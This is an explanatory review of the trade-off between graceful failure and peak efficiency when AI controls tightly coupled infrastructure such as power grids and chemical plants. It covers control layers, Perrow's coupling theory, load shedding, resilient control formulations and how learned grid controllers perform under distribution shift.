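# Graceful failure versus peak efficiency in AI control of tightly coupled critical infrastructure

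## Background: how infrastructure is controlled, and what tight coupling means

Graceful failure and peak efficiency are competing aims in the automatic control of power grids, process plants, cooling systems and water networks. A system fails gracefully when the loss of service grows in proportion to the disturbance, the most important functions last longest and operators can reverse the loss. Peak efficiency is the operating point with the best expected output or cost, according to the controller's model. That point usually lies close to a physical or safety limit. The margin between the operating point and the limit brings no gain in normal conditions, but it lets the system absorb a shock.

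A hypothetical plant can process 1,000 tonnes of material a day before a safety device shuts it down. Running at 97% of that limit instead of 90% produces an extra 70 tonnes a day. If a change in the raw material adds the equivalent of 50 tonnes to the load on the equipment, the plant at 90% rises to 95% and keeps running, but the plant at 97% would reach 102%, so it shuts down. If the shutdown lasts a day, the owner loses 970 tonnes, or about fourteen days of the extra production. An owner who expects one such upset a year will still choose 97%, and will come out ahead if the estimate is right. This calculation depends heavily on that estimate and excludes the losses of anyone downstream who needed the 970 tonnes.

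Como (2017) observed in *On resilient control of dynamical flow networks* that transport and energy networks run ever closer to capacity. Better sensors, fast communications and real-time decisions have increased what operators can gain from optimisation, but according to Como they have also increased systemic risk.

### The layers of control

Operational technology refers to the computers and devices that monitor or change physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, divides into sensors, controllers and actuators. A sensor measures a physical property such as pressure. The controller compares the measurement with a set point (the value the loop should hold) and corrects any difference by moving an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, which changes the process. The change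 then shows up in the next measurement. Engineers call this feedback, or closed-loop control.

Feedback loops are fast and simple. In the simulated chemical plant of *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), the lowest controllers adjust eleven valves and the speed of the reactor's agitator every 36 seconds. They use a proportional-integral rule, which adds a term proportional to the present error to a term proportional to the error accumulated over time. The second term removes persistent small offsets. The rule does not take profit into account, and the loop holds whatever set point it receives, however close that is to a limit.

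The supervisory layer picks the set points. On a single site, such as a refinery or a power station, it is usually part of a distributed control system. For equipment spread over a region, such as pipelines or a transmission grid, operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). A control centre collects readings from field sites at intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send back new set points. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a further split in modern chemical plants. Real-time optimisation uses production targets and plant measurements to find the most economical operating point. A supervisory controller below it steers the plant to that point, and the feedback loops carry out the controller's commands within seconds. The choice between 97% and 90% is made in this part of the system.

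A separate protection layer consists of devices that trip or shut down equipment when a limit is crossed, without waiting for the supervisory layer. NIST notes that a protective relay on a power line usually has local programming that lets it act without instructions from the control centre. In the simulated chemical plant, interlocks halt production if reactor pressure passes 3,000 kilopascals, reactor temperature passes 175 °C, or the liquid level in any of three vessels leaves its permitted range. A trip protects equipment by taking it out of service, which creates a new disturbance for the rest of the system. For instance, when a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power shifts at once to the neighbouring lines.

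Human operators watch the process on screens, adjust set points and controller settings, and can put equipment into manual mode. NIST's handbook calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, but also says that people may be unable to meet the timing demands of some processes, which therefore need automatic control. Both points apply to a power grid, where an operator has time to think about tomorrow's schedule but cannot react as fast as a relay.

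### Where AI enters, and whether it advises or acts

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partners in six other countries, sorts uses of AI by level. Field devices mostly supply data for training. Some local controllers run small pre-trained models that flag anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. In the supervisory layers, predictive models check for early signs of equipment trouble, forecast maintenance and give operators recommendations. Large language models are typically used in business offices, often on data exported from the plant.

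Most of these uses are advisory. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes decision-support software that gives control-room staff insights and recommendations during critical moments, but the staff still make the decisions. A learned model can also take part in control, either by supplying set points in place of real-time optimisation or by replacing the supervisory controller outright. AI can be used in the protection layer too. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from a committee of relay engineers, lists the use of neural networks to detect high-impedance faults as an emerging application. These faults, such as a broken line lying on dry ground, draw too little current to trip an ordinary relay.

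In an intermediate arrangement, a neural network can propose a control action and a physics-based check can verify it before it takes effect. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a study of electricity transmission and distribution for the US Department of Energy, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) recommended introducing AI gradually. Utilities would first run it alongside human decision-makers, then let it recommend actions for people to approve, and let it act without approval only for specific functions, after it has met clear criteria. They also ranked applications by how much harm a compromised or faulty model could do, from predictive maintenance (lowest) to autonomous real-time control of the grid (highest).

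CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. The 2026 chemical-plant study limits its AI, a reasoning model, to the supervisory layer, while conventional feedback loops and interlocks continue to run underneath. This keeps the AI away from the trip settings, but the AI can still influence how close to them the plant operates.

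### Objective, constraint, disturbance and plant model

An optimising controller works from a plant model, a set of equations that predicts how the plant will respond. For the simulated chemical plant the equations have the compact form

$$\dot{x} = f(x,u,d), \qquad y = h(x) + v$$

The state $x$ is a list of 50 numbers that describe the plant at one moment, and $\dot{x}$ is their rate of change. The inputs $u$ are the twelve quantities that the controllers can adjust. The disturbances $d$ are changes that the controllers do not make, such as a shift in the composition of the feed or warmer cooling water, and the simulation has 28 channels for them. The controllers receive $y$, a list of 41 measurements, each with some noise $v$, rather than $x$ itself.

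A constraint is a condition that the plant must satisfy. The pressure constraint can be written as $g(x) \le 0$, where $g(x)$ is the reactor pressure minus the limit of 3,000 kilopascals. The margin is 90 kilopascals at a pressure of 2,910 kilopascals (97% of the limit) and 300 kilopascals at 2,700 (90% of the limit). The interlock stops the plant as soon as $g(x)$ becomes positive.

The objective function is the score that the controller tries to improve. In its simplest form it adds up a cost over time:

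$$\min_{u}\ \sum_{k} \ell(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x_k) \le 0$$

Here $\ell$ might be the cost of fuel in each time step $k$, and the model predicts the states $x_k$. On a power grid, the usual objectives are lower cost, smaller losses or better reliability. Anything left out of both the objective and the constraints has no weight in the controller's choice. If both omit the ability to restart quickly, the controller will give up that ability for any saving, however small.

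The equations describe the plant exactly only in a simulation. In a real facility, the controller relies on an approximation of $f$, which engineers derive from physics or fit to past data, and on assumptions about which disturbances are likely. A solution that is optimal for the model can therefore be a poor choice for the plant.

Model predictive control uses the model while the plant is running. At each step the controller starts from the latest measurements, predicts the effects of different sequences of inputs over a short horizon, and picks the best-scoring sequence that meets the constraints. It applies only the first move, then measures again and recalculates, so prediction errors do not simply accumulate. *Economic model predictive control of integrated energy systems* (2022) describes, for comparison, a typical controller that recalculates every 5 seconds and looks 12 steps, or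 one minute, ahead. Its objective penalises departures from targets set by a slower optimiser. Economic model predictive control puts operating cost into the controller's own objective, so the controller can revise the economic target as conditions change. In both versions, the calculation does not account for a danger that takes longer to develop than the horizon, unless a slower layer or an extra constraint covers it.

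Reinforcement learning does most of its computation in advance, during training. A program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many trials it adjusts its decision rule, or policy, towards actions that earn more reward in total. The trained policy then turns measurements directly into actions, without solving an optimisation problem each time. Stewart and colleagues report that researchers have studied the method for battery dispatch, network switching and the automatic balancing of generation. They also note that training on realistic simulators requires good grid models, which are hard to obtain. A limit that is an explicit constraint in model predictive control often becomes a penalty in the reward, so how reliably the policy stays within that limit depends on its training.

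### Coupling and interaction

When a machine trips, whether the loss stays small depends on what the rest of the system was relying on it to do. The standard terms for describing this come from the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow classified systems along two dimensions, coupling and interaction.

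Coupling concerns how quickly and how surely a change in one part reaches the others. In a tightly coupled system, in the definition of Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, each part has close links to many others, so a change in one can rapidly alter the rest. Loosely coupled systems have fewer or weaker links and can absorb a failure without losing stability. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article, set out the practical signs:

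| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | The process cannot wait | The process can wait |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Changeable |
| Ways to reach the goal | One | Several |
| Slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Little | Some |
| Buffers and substitutes | Only what designers built in | Others may be at hand by luck |

The frequency of a power grid is tightly coupled. An abrupt change in generation or demand affects the frequency everywhere on the grid, so a disturbance in Atlanta could appear in measurements in Albany, New York (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). Designers can loosen the coupling in a system, as they have in air traffic control. Controllers divide the airspace into sectors with carefully limited handovers, and they keep aircraft far enough apart for someone to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous.

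Interaction concerns how a system's parts affect one another and whether people can follow those effects. Perrow calls a system "linear" when its parts affect one another in an expected, visible order; the term is unrelated to linear equations. A dam is linear because engineers can understand what has happened when a component fails, even if they can do nothing about it. In a complex system, parts that seem unrelated can affect one another through shared equipment, physical closeness or feedback, and operators often have only indirect information about these effects. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm a later one is complex because trouble in the later stage can affect the earlier one through the shared heat.

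The two dimensions are independent. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, since nobody can isolate a failed part from the rest. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher and delay or retract a bad decision. Three Mile Island was both complex and tightly coupled. The staff could easily have dealt with any one of the four failures that coincided there. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators' trained response made the accident worse. Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, a view that Dulac and colleagues consider too pessimistic.

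Both sides think designers choose tight coupling deliberately, for its benefits. Perrow contrasts Canada's CANDU reactors, which are reportedly more forgiving and safer, with the far more efficient type that the United States adopted from its nuclear navy. Dulac and colleagues also trace tightly coupled designs to the desire for more function and efficiency, but they argue that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals.

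Coupling also varies with how hard operators run a system. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, hydropower can replace coal power when demand on a grid is low, which loosens the coupling. At high demand, the substitute plants may already be running, leaving the grid with less slack. A controller that finds a profitable use for every idle unit can therefore tighten a grid's coupling without anyone altering its design. CISA and its partners describe a related effect on decisions, saying that relying on AI in industrial control could increase the risk of cascading failure because actions become more tightly coupled.

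Perrow argued that tight coupling and complex interactions call for conflicting kinds of control. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But when small faults combine in unexpected ways, only the people close to the equipment can make sense of them, so complex interactions call for local control. Perrow saw no clear way to resolve this conflict without a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient. An automated supervisory controller gives an operator the central view and the speed, but it handles unexpected combinations of faults only as well as its model or training allows. The practical question is when pursuing expected performance makes failures larger, and how much performance an operator has to give up to prevent that.

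## What counts as graceful failure

Engineers can describe how a system fails by plotting the service it delivers against the size of the disturbance. Take two hypothetical water networks that cost the same to run and meet all demand on a normal day. Let $d$ be the percentage of pumping capacity a disturbance removes, and $S(d)$ the percentage of demand the network can still meet.

In the first network, spare pumps cover the loss up to $d=10$. Beyond that, the operator closes valves district by district, and service falls by one point for each further point of lost capacity, so $S(20)=90$ and $S(40)=70$. In the second network, the remaining pumps speed up to cover the loss, which keeps service at 100 until $d=25$. At that point they overload and trip one after another, and service drops to 10.

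The second network does better in every disturbance between 10 and 25, so its operating record may look better for years. But a disturbance of 30 leaves the first network with 80% of its service and the second with at most 10%.

The slope of the curve is the service lost for each extra point of disturbance. A cliff is a place where a slightly larger disturbance causes a far larger loss. Edwards and Lee, in *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, a review of research on air traffic control, use a similar image, the "cliff-edge effect", for the sudden break of a brittle system. One way to rule out cliffs is to put a ceiling on the loss:

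$$S(0)-S(d)\le k\,d \quad \text{for every } d$$

The first network meets this condition with $k=1$. The second needs $k=3.6$, because it loses 90 points at $d=25$.

The curve does not show which functions fail first. Two networks can each lose 20% of their service, one by cutting off car washes and the other by cutting off a hospital. Edwards and Lee cite an ideal in which designers partition a system so that failures in non-critical parts cannot reach the critical ones.

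The curve also doesn't show recovery time. The first network's operator can reopen valves within the hour, while the second's may have to refill and flush the pipes. In *Network Resilience*, a review of ecosystems as well as infrastructure, Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) explain why some losses are hard to reverse. They describe a system by $dx/dt=f(\beta,x)$, where $x$ is its state and $\beta$ the conditions around it. A state is stable if $f=0$ and $\partial f/\partial x<0$ there, so that small deviations die out. At a critical value of $\beta$, the desired state can disappear, and the system shifts abruptly to a different one. If the new state is also stable under the old conditions, restoring those conditions may not restore the service.

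Protection settings can have a similar effect. POWER Magazine describes a 2024 event in which data centres took about a gigawatt of demand off the grid for hours. A faulty line had automatically reconnected several times, as lines often do in case the fault has cleared, and each attempt caused a voltage dip. The data centres' protection typically counts such dips, switches to backup power after three in a minute and stays on it until someone reconnects the site by hand.

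### Related terms

Several other terms describe how systems cope with trouble, and each covers a different part of the problem.

| Term | Meaning | Infrastructure example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Full service across a stated range of disturbances | A grid schedule that stays within all limits after the loss of any one power station |
| Fault tolerance | Correct operation despite a failed component, usually thanks to spares | A control centre whose standby server takes over from a failed one |
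| Fail-safe | A failure leaves equipment in a harmless state | A boiler's fuel valve that a spring closes when the power fails |
| Fail-operational | A function continues after a failure because stopping it would be dangerous | Cooling for a nuclear reactor that has just shut down |
| Resilience | Adjustment to disturbances and recovery from them | A utility that restores supply district by district after a storm |
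| Graceful extensibility | Capacity to stretch beyond the designed limits when something unforeseen happens | A hospital emergency department that reorganises after a mass-casualty event |

Robustness is the length of the flat part of the curve, so the second water network is more robust than the first. Fault tolerance extends the flat part when particular components fail, but spares do not help much when one cause disables them all. A fail-safe device can cause a sudden drop in service by design, as when the boiler valve closes and all the heat goes off.

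Resilience is the most loosely defined of these terms. Liu and colleagues report more than 70 definitions and sort them into three families, which concern how large a disturbance a system can endure, how quickly it recovers, and how well it can adapt. The working definition in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2011) covers all three, because it requires a system to adjust before, during and after a disruption so that it can keep performing as required.

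The systems engineer David Woods uses the term "graceful extensibility" for the opposite of brittleness, which *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines as a rapid collapse of performance once events push a system past its boundaries. *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* (Eisenberg) lists extensibility beside robustness, rebound (a return to the previous function) and adaptability. Engineers can design a system to fail gracefully, with an orderly loss of service, under any disturbance that someone has thought of. Woods is concerned with surprises that the designer's model does not account for, which require new resources, new priorities and, mostly, people who can improvise. He also thinks that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise.

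### Load shedding in stages

The standard example of designed graceful failure is automatic under-frequency load shedding. Generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step with its frequency, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and Australia. When supply falls short of demand, the missing energy comes from the generators' spinning rotors, which slow down, and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and each disconnection makes the shortfall worse. Load shedding interrupts this cascade by quickly cutting off some customers.

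The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) sets out the order of events when grid frequency falls. If the fall is slow enough, power stations first raise their output. Storage units that are charging must switch to generating or disconnect. Relays start to disconnect customers only after these steps, and grid companies must avoid deliberately adding to the time that relays and breakers need. The companies must also disconnect as few generators as possible, especially those whose rotating mass provides inertia, which slows a fall in frequency.

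As the rules stood at the end of 2020, the European Commission required shedding in continental Europe to start at 49 Hz with 5% of national demand and to reach 45% at 48 Hz. There had to be at least six steps, none larger than 10%. Between the two end points, the target $D$ (in per cent of demand) rises in a straight line as the frequency $f$ falls:

$$D(f)=5+40\,(49-f)$$

Suppose an operator spaces its six steps 0.2 Hz apart, with cumulative targets of 5, 13, 21, 29, 37 and 45%. Demand is 50,000 megawatts (MW), and a series of failures at power stations leaves a shortfall of 5,000 MW, or 10%, after all reserves have responded. At 49 Hz the first relays cut off 2,500 MW, which halves the shortfall and slows the fall in frequency. At 48.8 Hz the second group cuts off another 4,000 MW. Supply now exceeds demand by 1,500 MW, so the frequency rises, and the power stations reduce their output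 to hold it at 50 Hz. (The calculation ignores the small drop in demand that comes with a lower frequency.) About 87% of demand has power throughout, whereas an unchecked fall could have blacked out the whole grid.

Service therefore falls in steps as the shortfall grows. In the example, the operator sheds 13% to cover a shortfall of 10%, and smaller steps would reduce the excess. A shortfall well above 45% would exhaust the mandatory steps, and service would then drop abruptly, although operators may add further steps below 48 Hz. The European Commission set the final level of shedding at 60% in Ireland and 30% in the Nordic countries, where two steps can be enough.

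Local electricity companies determine the order in which circuits lose power. Powercor, a distributor in the Australian state of Victoria, explains in its proposal *Augmentation Under Frequency Load Shedding* (2025) that it nominates priorities among its circuits and the market operator, AEMO, assigns each one the frequency at which it disconnects. The relays act independently, generally in less than half a second. According to AEMO's *Under Frequency Load Shedding*, supply returns once the system is stable again. The scheme worked in Queensland in May 2021, when a fault at the Callide power station caused several generators and lines to trip. Powercor says that without load shedding, blackouts could have spread across the entire state.

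Rooftop solar panels are weakening the scheme in Victoria. Each relay there disconnects a large 66-kilovolt (kV) circuit and everything connected below it, including the panels. If the circuit is exporting power, disconnecting it deepens the shortfall. The annual minimum load available for shedding fell from nearly 2,000 MW in 2018 to 1,200 MW in 2022, and the market operator projected 576 MW by late 2026. Some circuits with large wind and solar farms export power up to 60% of the time. Powercor wants to spend A$22.3 million over five years on relays for smaller circuits, which would not trip while those circuits are exporting. Customers would not notice the decline in sheddable load on an ordinary day, so an operator has to measure it to know whether the scheme can still work.

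### Resilient control: relaxing requirements at a price

Load shedding gives up one requirement, supplying everyone, to meet a more important one, keeping the grid running. Engineers set the terms of this trade-off in advance, whereas in *Resilient Control* (Chamon, Amice and colleagues, 2020) the optimisation determines them.

Their starting point is the usual robust controller:

$$\min_z\ J(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\left[g(z,\Xi)\le 0\right]\ge 1-\delta$$

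Here $z$ is the control plan, $J$ its cost and $\Xi$ a random disturbance. The functions $g$ express the requirements, such as the constraint on reactor pressure. The plan must satisfy all of them with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$, the plan must meet the requirements in at least 99% of cases, but the condition doesn't limit how severely it may violate them in the rest. Setting $\delta=0$ covers every modelled case, but $J$ may then be very high, or there may be no plan that meets the requirements.

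The resilient version gives each requirement $i$ an allowance $s_i(\xi)\ge 0$ for each possible disturbance $\xi$, and charges a price $h$ for using it:

$$\min_{z,s}\ J(z)+\mathbb{E}\left[h(s(\Xi))\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(z,\xi)\le s_i(\xi)\ \text{ for all } \xi$$

The controller minimises operating cost plus the expected penalty for violating requirements. It loosens a requirement until loosening it slightly more would add as much to the expected penalty as it would save in operating cost. If the penalty grows with the square of the violation, the controller allows larger violations when a requirement is hard to meet or a disturbance is unlikely.

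Chamon and colleagues also proved that the resilient controller becomes a robust one again when it incurs a fixed penalty for breaking any requirement, regardless of the violation's size. This helps explain why cliffs occur, because once the controller has broken a requirement, keeping the violation small doesn't reduce the penalty.

Three simulations illustrate the difference between robust and resilient plans. In the first, a shepherd must choose where to stand to watch sheep scattered over a field, but can see at most 90% of it. The robust plan, with $\delta=0.2$, moves the shepherd only as far from home as needed to meet the requirement. The resilient plan moves the shepherd farther, to the centre, so that no sheep can be far out of view.

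In the second simulation, a small drone pushes a box of unknown weight out of its way. The robust controller reaches the target area with a light box but fails with a medium or heavy one. The resilient controller exceeds its thrust limit to push the medium box almost all the way, but stops early with the heavy one. In the third simulation, gusts of wind drive a drone towards a wall. The controller replans at every step and avoids a crash by exceeding the thrust limit and overshooting the safe zone on the side away from the wall.

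These demonstrations are small, and the drone also exceeded its thrust limit unnecessarily, to fly faster. Chamon and colleagues accept that when hardware sets a limit, the robust solution is the only practical one. They formulated a problem that combines hard limits for critical requirements with penalties for violating the others, but did not solve it. The method also depends on the designer's probabilities. If the designer sets the probability of a dangerous disturbance too low, the expected penalty for a violation will also be too low, and the controller will allow too large a violation when that disturbance occurs.

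### Weakening requirements and restoring them

*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu and Garlan, 2024) treats degradation and recovery as the same operation in opposite directions. Software weakens a requirement when the system can no longer meet it, then strengthens it again when conditions improve.

The designer writes each requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time, and sets an ideal value and a minimum acceptable one. For an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline, these might be 100 and 50 newtons of thrust. A score called robustness (a narrower use of the word than above) measures how far the vehicle is from violating a requirement. If thrust drops to 80 newtons, the score is −20 against the ideal requirement of 100 and +10 against a requirement weakened to 70. The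 difference between the scores, 30, is the degree of weakening.

During a failure, the software searches for the control actions and the new requirement that together minimise this number. During recovery, it maximises the degree of strengthening. Both searches use a model of the vehicle and its surroundings to predict what each sequence of actions would do. Constantly checking whether a change is needed would take too much computation, so the search is triggered by designated events, such as a thruster failure or clearer water.

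Chu and Garlan compared their method with an existing one, which uses responses fixed at design time, in 100 randomly generated simulations with murky water and failing thrusters. The vehicle inspected an average of 86.10 metres of pipeline with their method, against 49.63 with the existing one. The results also varied more with their method, with a standard deviation of 36.68 metres against 23.30. The higher average is a gain in service, but an operator worried about sudden collapses in performance would want to see the worst runs.

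Speed is another obstacle for infrastructure. The search added an average of 0.35 seconds to each control cycle, which was acceptable for a vehicle that updates its commands every half second, but a load-shedding relay has only about that long to finish operating. The solver also found no solution in just under 2% of adaptation cycles, so the vehicle would need a simple fallback then. Chu and Garlan do not recommend the method for non-negotiable safety requirements, such as collision avoidance.

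### Hard cases

A generator that disconnects when voltage or frequency strays too far protects an expensive turbine and may be able to restart within hours. Its owner could fairly call that graceful, but the grid loses supply when it is already short. Woods calls this pattern "working at cross-purposes": each group pursues its local goals in a way that undermines the common one. Whether the disconnection counts as graceful depends on whose service is measured. For critical infrastructure, it makes sense to measure service to all the network's customers, and by that measure a disconnection that protects one machine can be a step in a cascading failure.

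Large consumers can cause the same problem in reverse. Henry's *Large Load Risk* reports that on 22 July 2026, a fault on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia led numerous data centres to switch to backup power. PJM, the regional grid operator, put the first drop in demand at 2,970 MW. This raised the voltage, and a second group of data centres with 1,099 MW disconnected as well. *Incident Review*, by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes an earlier event of this kind in which the voltage reached 7% above nominal and operators had to switch off voltage-supporting equipment to lower it.

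One remedy is a ride-through requirement, under which equipment must stay connected during specified disturbances. Owners then accept a little more stress on their own machines for the benefit of the network. Standards for large computing sites are being developed in the United States. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that draft rules would cover sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in November.

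Shutting down can itself be hazardous. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and a chemical reactor may need stirring and cooling until its contents have finished reacting. Air traffic control can't stop while aircraft are still flying. Edwards and Lee adopt a definition that suits such systems, requiring that safety hold until demand has fallen to a level the degraded system can handle. Under this definition, a chemical plant should lose production first and cooling and pressure relief last. A curve of tonnes produced would look the same whether or not cooling survived the shutdown, so safety functions need a separate curve, which must stay flat through much larger disturbances.

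A slow decline looks graceful on the curve but can hide a fault until it is too late to act. Suppose deposits build up in a heat exchanger and the controller compensates by pumping more cooling water. Over ten months the pump goes from 60% of its capacity to 100%, while the temperature stays at its set point. The pump can then deliver no more water, and a small change in the feed that would have been harmless a year earlier trips the plant. Woods calls the exhausted state "saturation" and the resulting breakdown "decompensation". Edwards and Lee cite a comparable case in aviation, in which an autopilot compensates for a worsening situation until its rules no longer apply, then disconnects and leaves the aircraft to pilots who may not know that anything is wrong.

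A drop in service therefore comes too late to be the only warning. Woods proposes tracking the remaining capacity to respond against what current and coming events will require. The heat exchanger loses four points of that capacity a month, so an alarm at 80% pump load would give the operator five months to clean it.

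## What AI controllers gain, and how they behave outside their training conditions

AI that controls equipment directly, instead of advising staff, usually runs at a site owned by a single company, such as a data centre or a chemical plant, and the published results are savings in ordinary operation. Evidence on how AI controllers behave in unfamiliar conditions comes mainly from simulated power grids, where researchers can disconnect lines and cause blackouts without harming anyone.

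### Where AI advises and where it acts

TenneT, which runs the transmission grid in the Netherlands and part of Germany, developed a tool called GridOptions for relieving overloaded lines. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. GridOptions gives operators a range of plans with evidence for and against each, and the operators decide. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) describes it as combining dynamic programming, which solves a long problem stage by stage, with grid-specific rules, so it is not a learned controller. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such deployments were still at an early stage.

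American utilities also use AI mainly for advice. Stewart and colleagues report that in March 2025 Dairyland Power Cooperative presented VoltWrite, a private generative AI system that it also offers to other rural cooperatives. A year later, EPRI, a US research institute for electric power, included in its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) a tool that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and another that runs grid studies for an engineer to review. Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) reported in October that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that uneven results and a lack of audit trails were holding back wider use. The US Department of Energy wants to go further. Its Genesis Mission funds tools for managing grid operations and supporting operators in real time, according to Larson's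 *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

Direct control has a longer record in cooling and chemical processing. Google DeepMind said in 2016 that its machine-learning system had cut cooling energy at a Google data centre by up to 40%. In 2018 it said the system was controlling cooling directly at several sites, with average energy savings of about 30% compared with their earlier operation. The system chose new settings every five minutes, software checked them against safety limits, and staff could return to conventional control at any time. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) suggested that grid operators might one day have a similar system to recommend actions.

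In early 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Staff had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand. The plant's next owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently in 2023 and reported that the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control.

These figures come from the companies that built or bought the systems. They are good evidence that a learned controller can find a cheaper operating point than the previous method. But they are averages over normal operation, with older controls on standby, so they don't show how the controllers would perform in situations they had never encountered.

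### Distribution shift and misleading averages

Let $P$ be the distribution of the simulated episodes used in training, and $\xi$ one episode with its own weather, demand and outages. Reinforcement learning maximises the average

$$J_P(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\left[R(\pi,\xi)\right]$$

where $R(\pi,\xi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in episode $\xi$. In service, the situations come from a different distribution, $Q$, and the difference between $P$ and $Q$ is called distribution shift. An outage that occurs in one training episode in 10,000 has almost no effect on the average, so the policy gains almost nothing by learning to handle it. An outage that never occurs in training has no effect at all. If it happens in service, the policy will still produce an action, because a neural network returns an output for any input.

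Researchers can also leave the hardest cases out of training data on purpose. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) trains models on the decisions of two search-based controllers on a simulated grid, but excludes scenarios that those controllers failed to complete. Failed runs may contain few decisions worth copying, but excluding them leaves the models with no examples of the conditions in which the controllers failed.

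Averages can hide rare failures in testing too. Suppose controller A completes 98 of 100 simulated four-week episodes but blacks out the grid on the first morning of the other two. Controller B blacks out the grid in every episode, about 13 hours before the end. Both survive for about 98% of the total time, so a grid company would need more than the average to tell them apart.

For this reason, the spread of results matters as much as the mean. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) describes a learned controller that restores supply after outages in a simulated network of 123 nodes. Across 100 scenarios outside its training data, its score for energy supplied averaged 0.68 but varied widely between outages, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

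A small test may miss a rare situation. If the situation occurs in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance that it never appears in $n$ independent test episodes is $(1-p)^n$. A situation that occurs in one in a hundred episodes has a 79% chance of never appearing in 24 test episodes.

### The grid-control competitions

The best-known tests of learned grid controllers are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which ran from 2019 to 2023. They use Grid2Op, a simulator built by the French transmission operator RTE. Every five minutes of simulated time, the competing program (the agent) can reroute power by changing how lines connect inside substations, which costs almost nothing, or change the output of power stations, which is expensive. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and the episode ends as soon as any customer's demand goes unmet.

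In the first competition, on a grid with 14 substations, the seven leading entries all beat simple baselines. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that reinforcement learning achieved the best results.

The 2020 competition tested robustness on a larger grid over 24 separate weeks. An "opponent" program disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. An agent scored 0 if it matched taking no action, 80 if it completed every week, and up to 20 more points for lower operating costs. The organisers also tested the leading agents under the conditions of an earlier competition, which differed only in having no opponent, and tested an agent from that competition against the opponent.

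| Agent | Opponent in training | Score without opponent | Score with opponent | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zenghsh3 | No | 58.21 | 19.10 | 67% |
| rl_agent | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 | 14% |
| binbinchen | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 | 18% |
| lujixiang | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 | 39% |
| Simple baseline | Not trained | 25.75 | 10.76 | 58% |

The agent trained without an opponent lost two-thirds of its score when it faced one, but still beat the simple baseline. The other three lost less and also scored higher when there was no opponent, so in this comparison robustness did not reduce their normal performance. The agents differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment, and *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) treats the result only as a sign that training with an opponent may help.

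The competition also tested changes in energy supply. Agents trained on data in which renewables supplied between 10% and 30% of the energy, then faced unfamiliar mixes. At least one agent completed each week with 17% or 22% renewables. No agent completed seven of the other weeks, all of which had 27% or 32% renewables. Only the 32% mix lay outside the training range, so distribution shift can't explain all the failures. Marot and colleagues judged three of the seven weeks impossible because too many lines were overloaded at the start.

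These competitions also provide some of the best evidence for learned control. The winner of the robustness track, a learned agent from Baidu, scored 59.26. The best entry based on a simple expert system scored 41.38, and the organisers' own expert system scored about 25. In one simulated December week, the Baidu agent was the only one to survive the loss of a major high-voltage line. It took 20 actions over four hours, some in sequences of three to five steps. Marot and colleagues consider some of these sequences superhuman, because operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. The agent then lost control of the grid after another attack, which they thought a human could most probably have handled.

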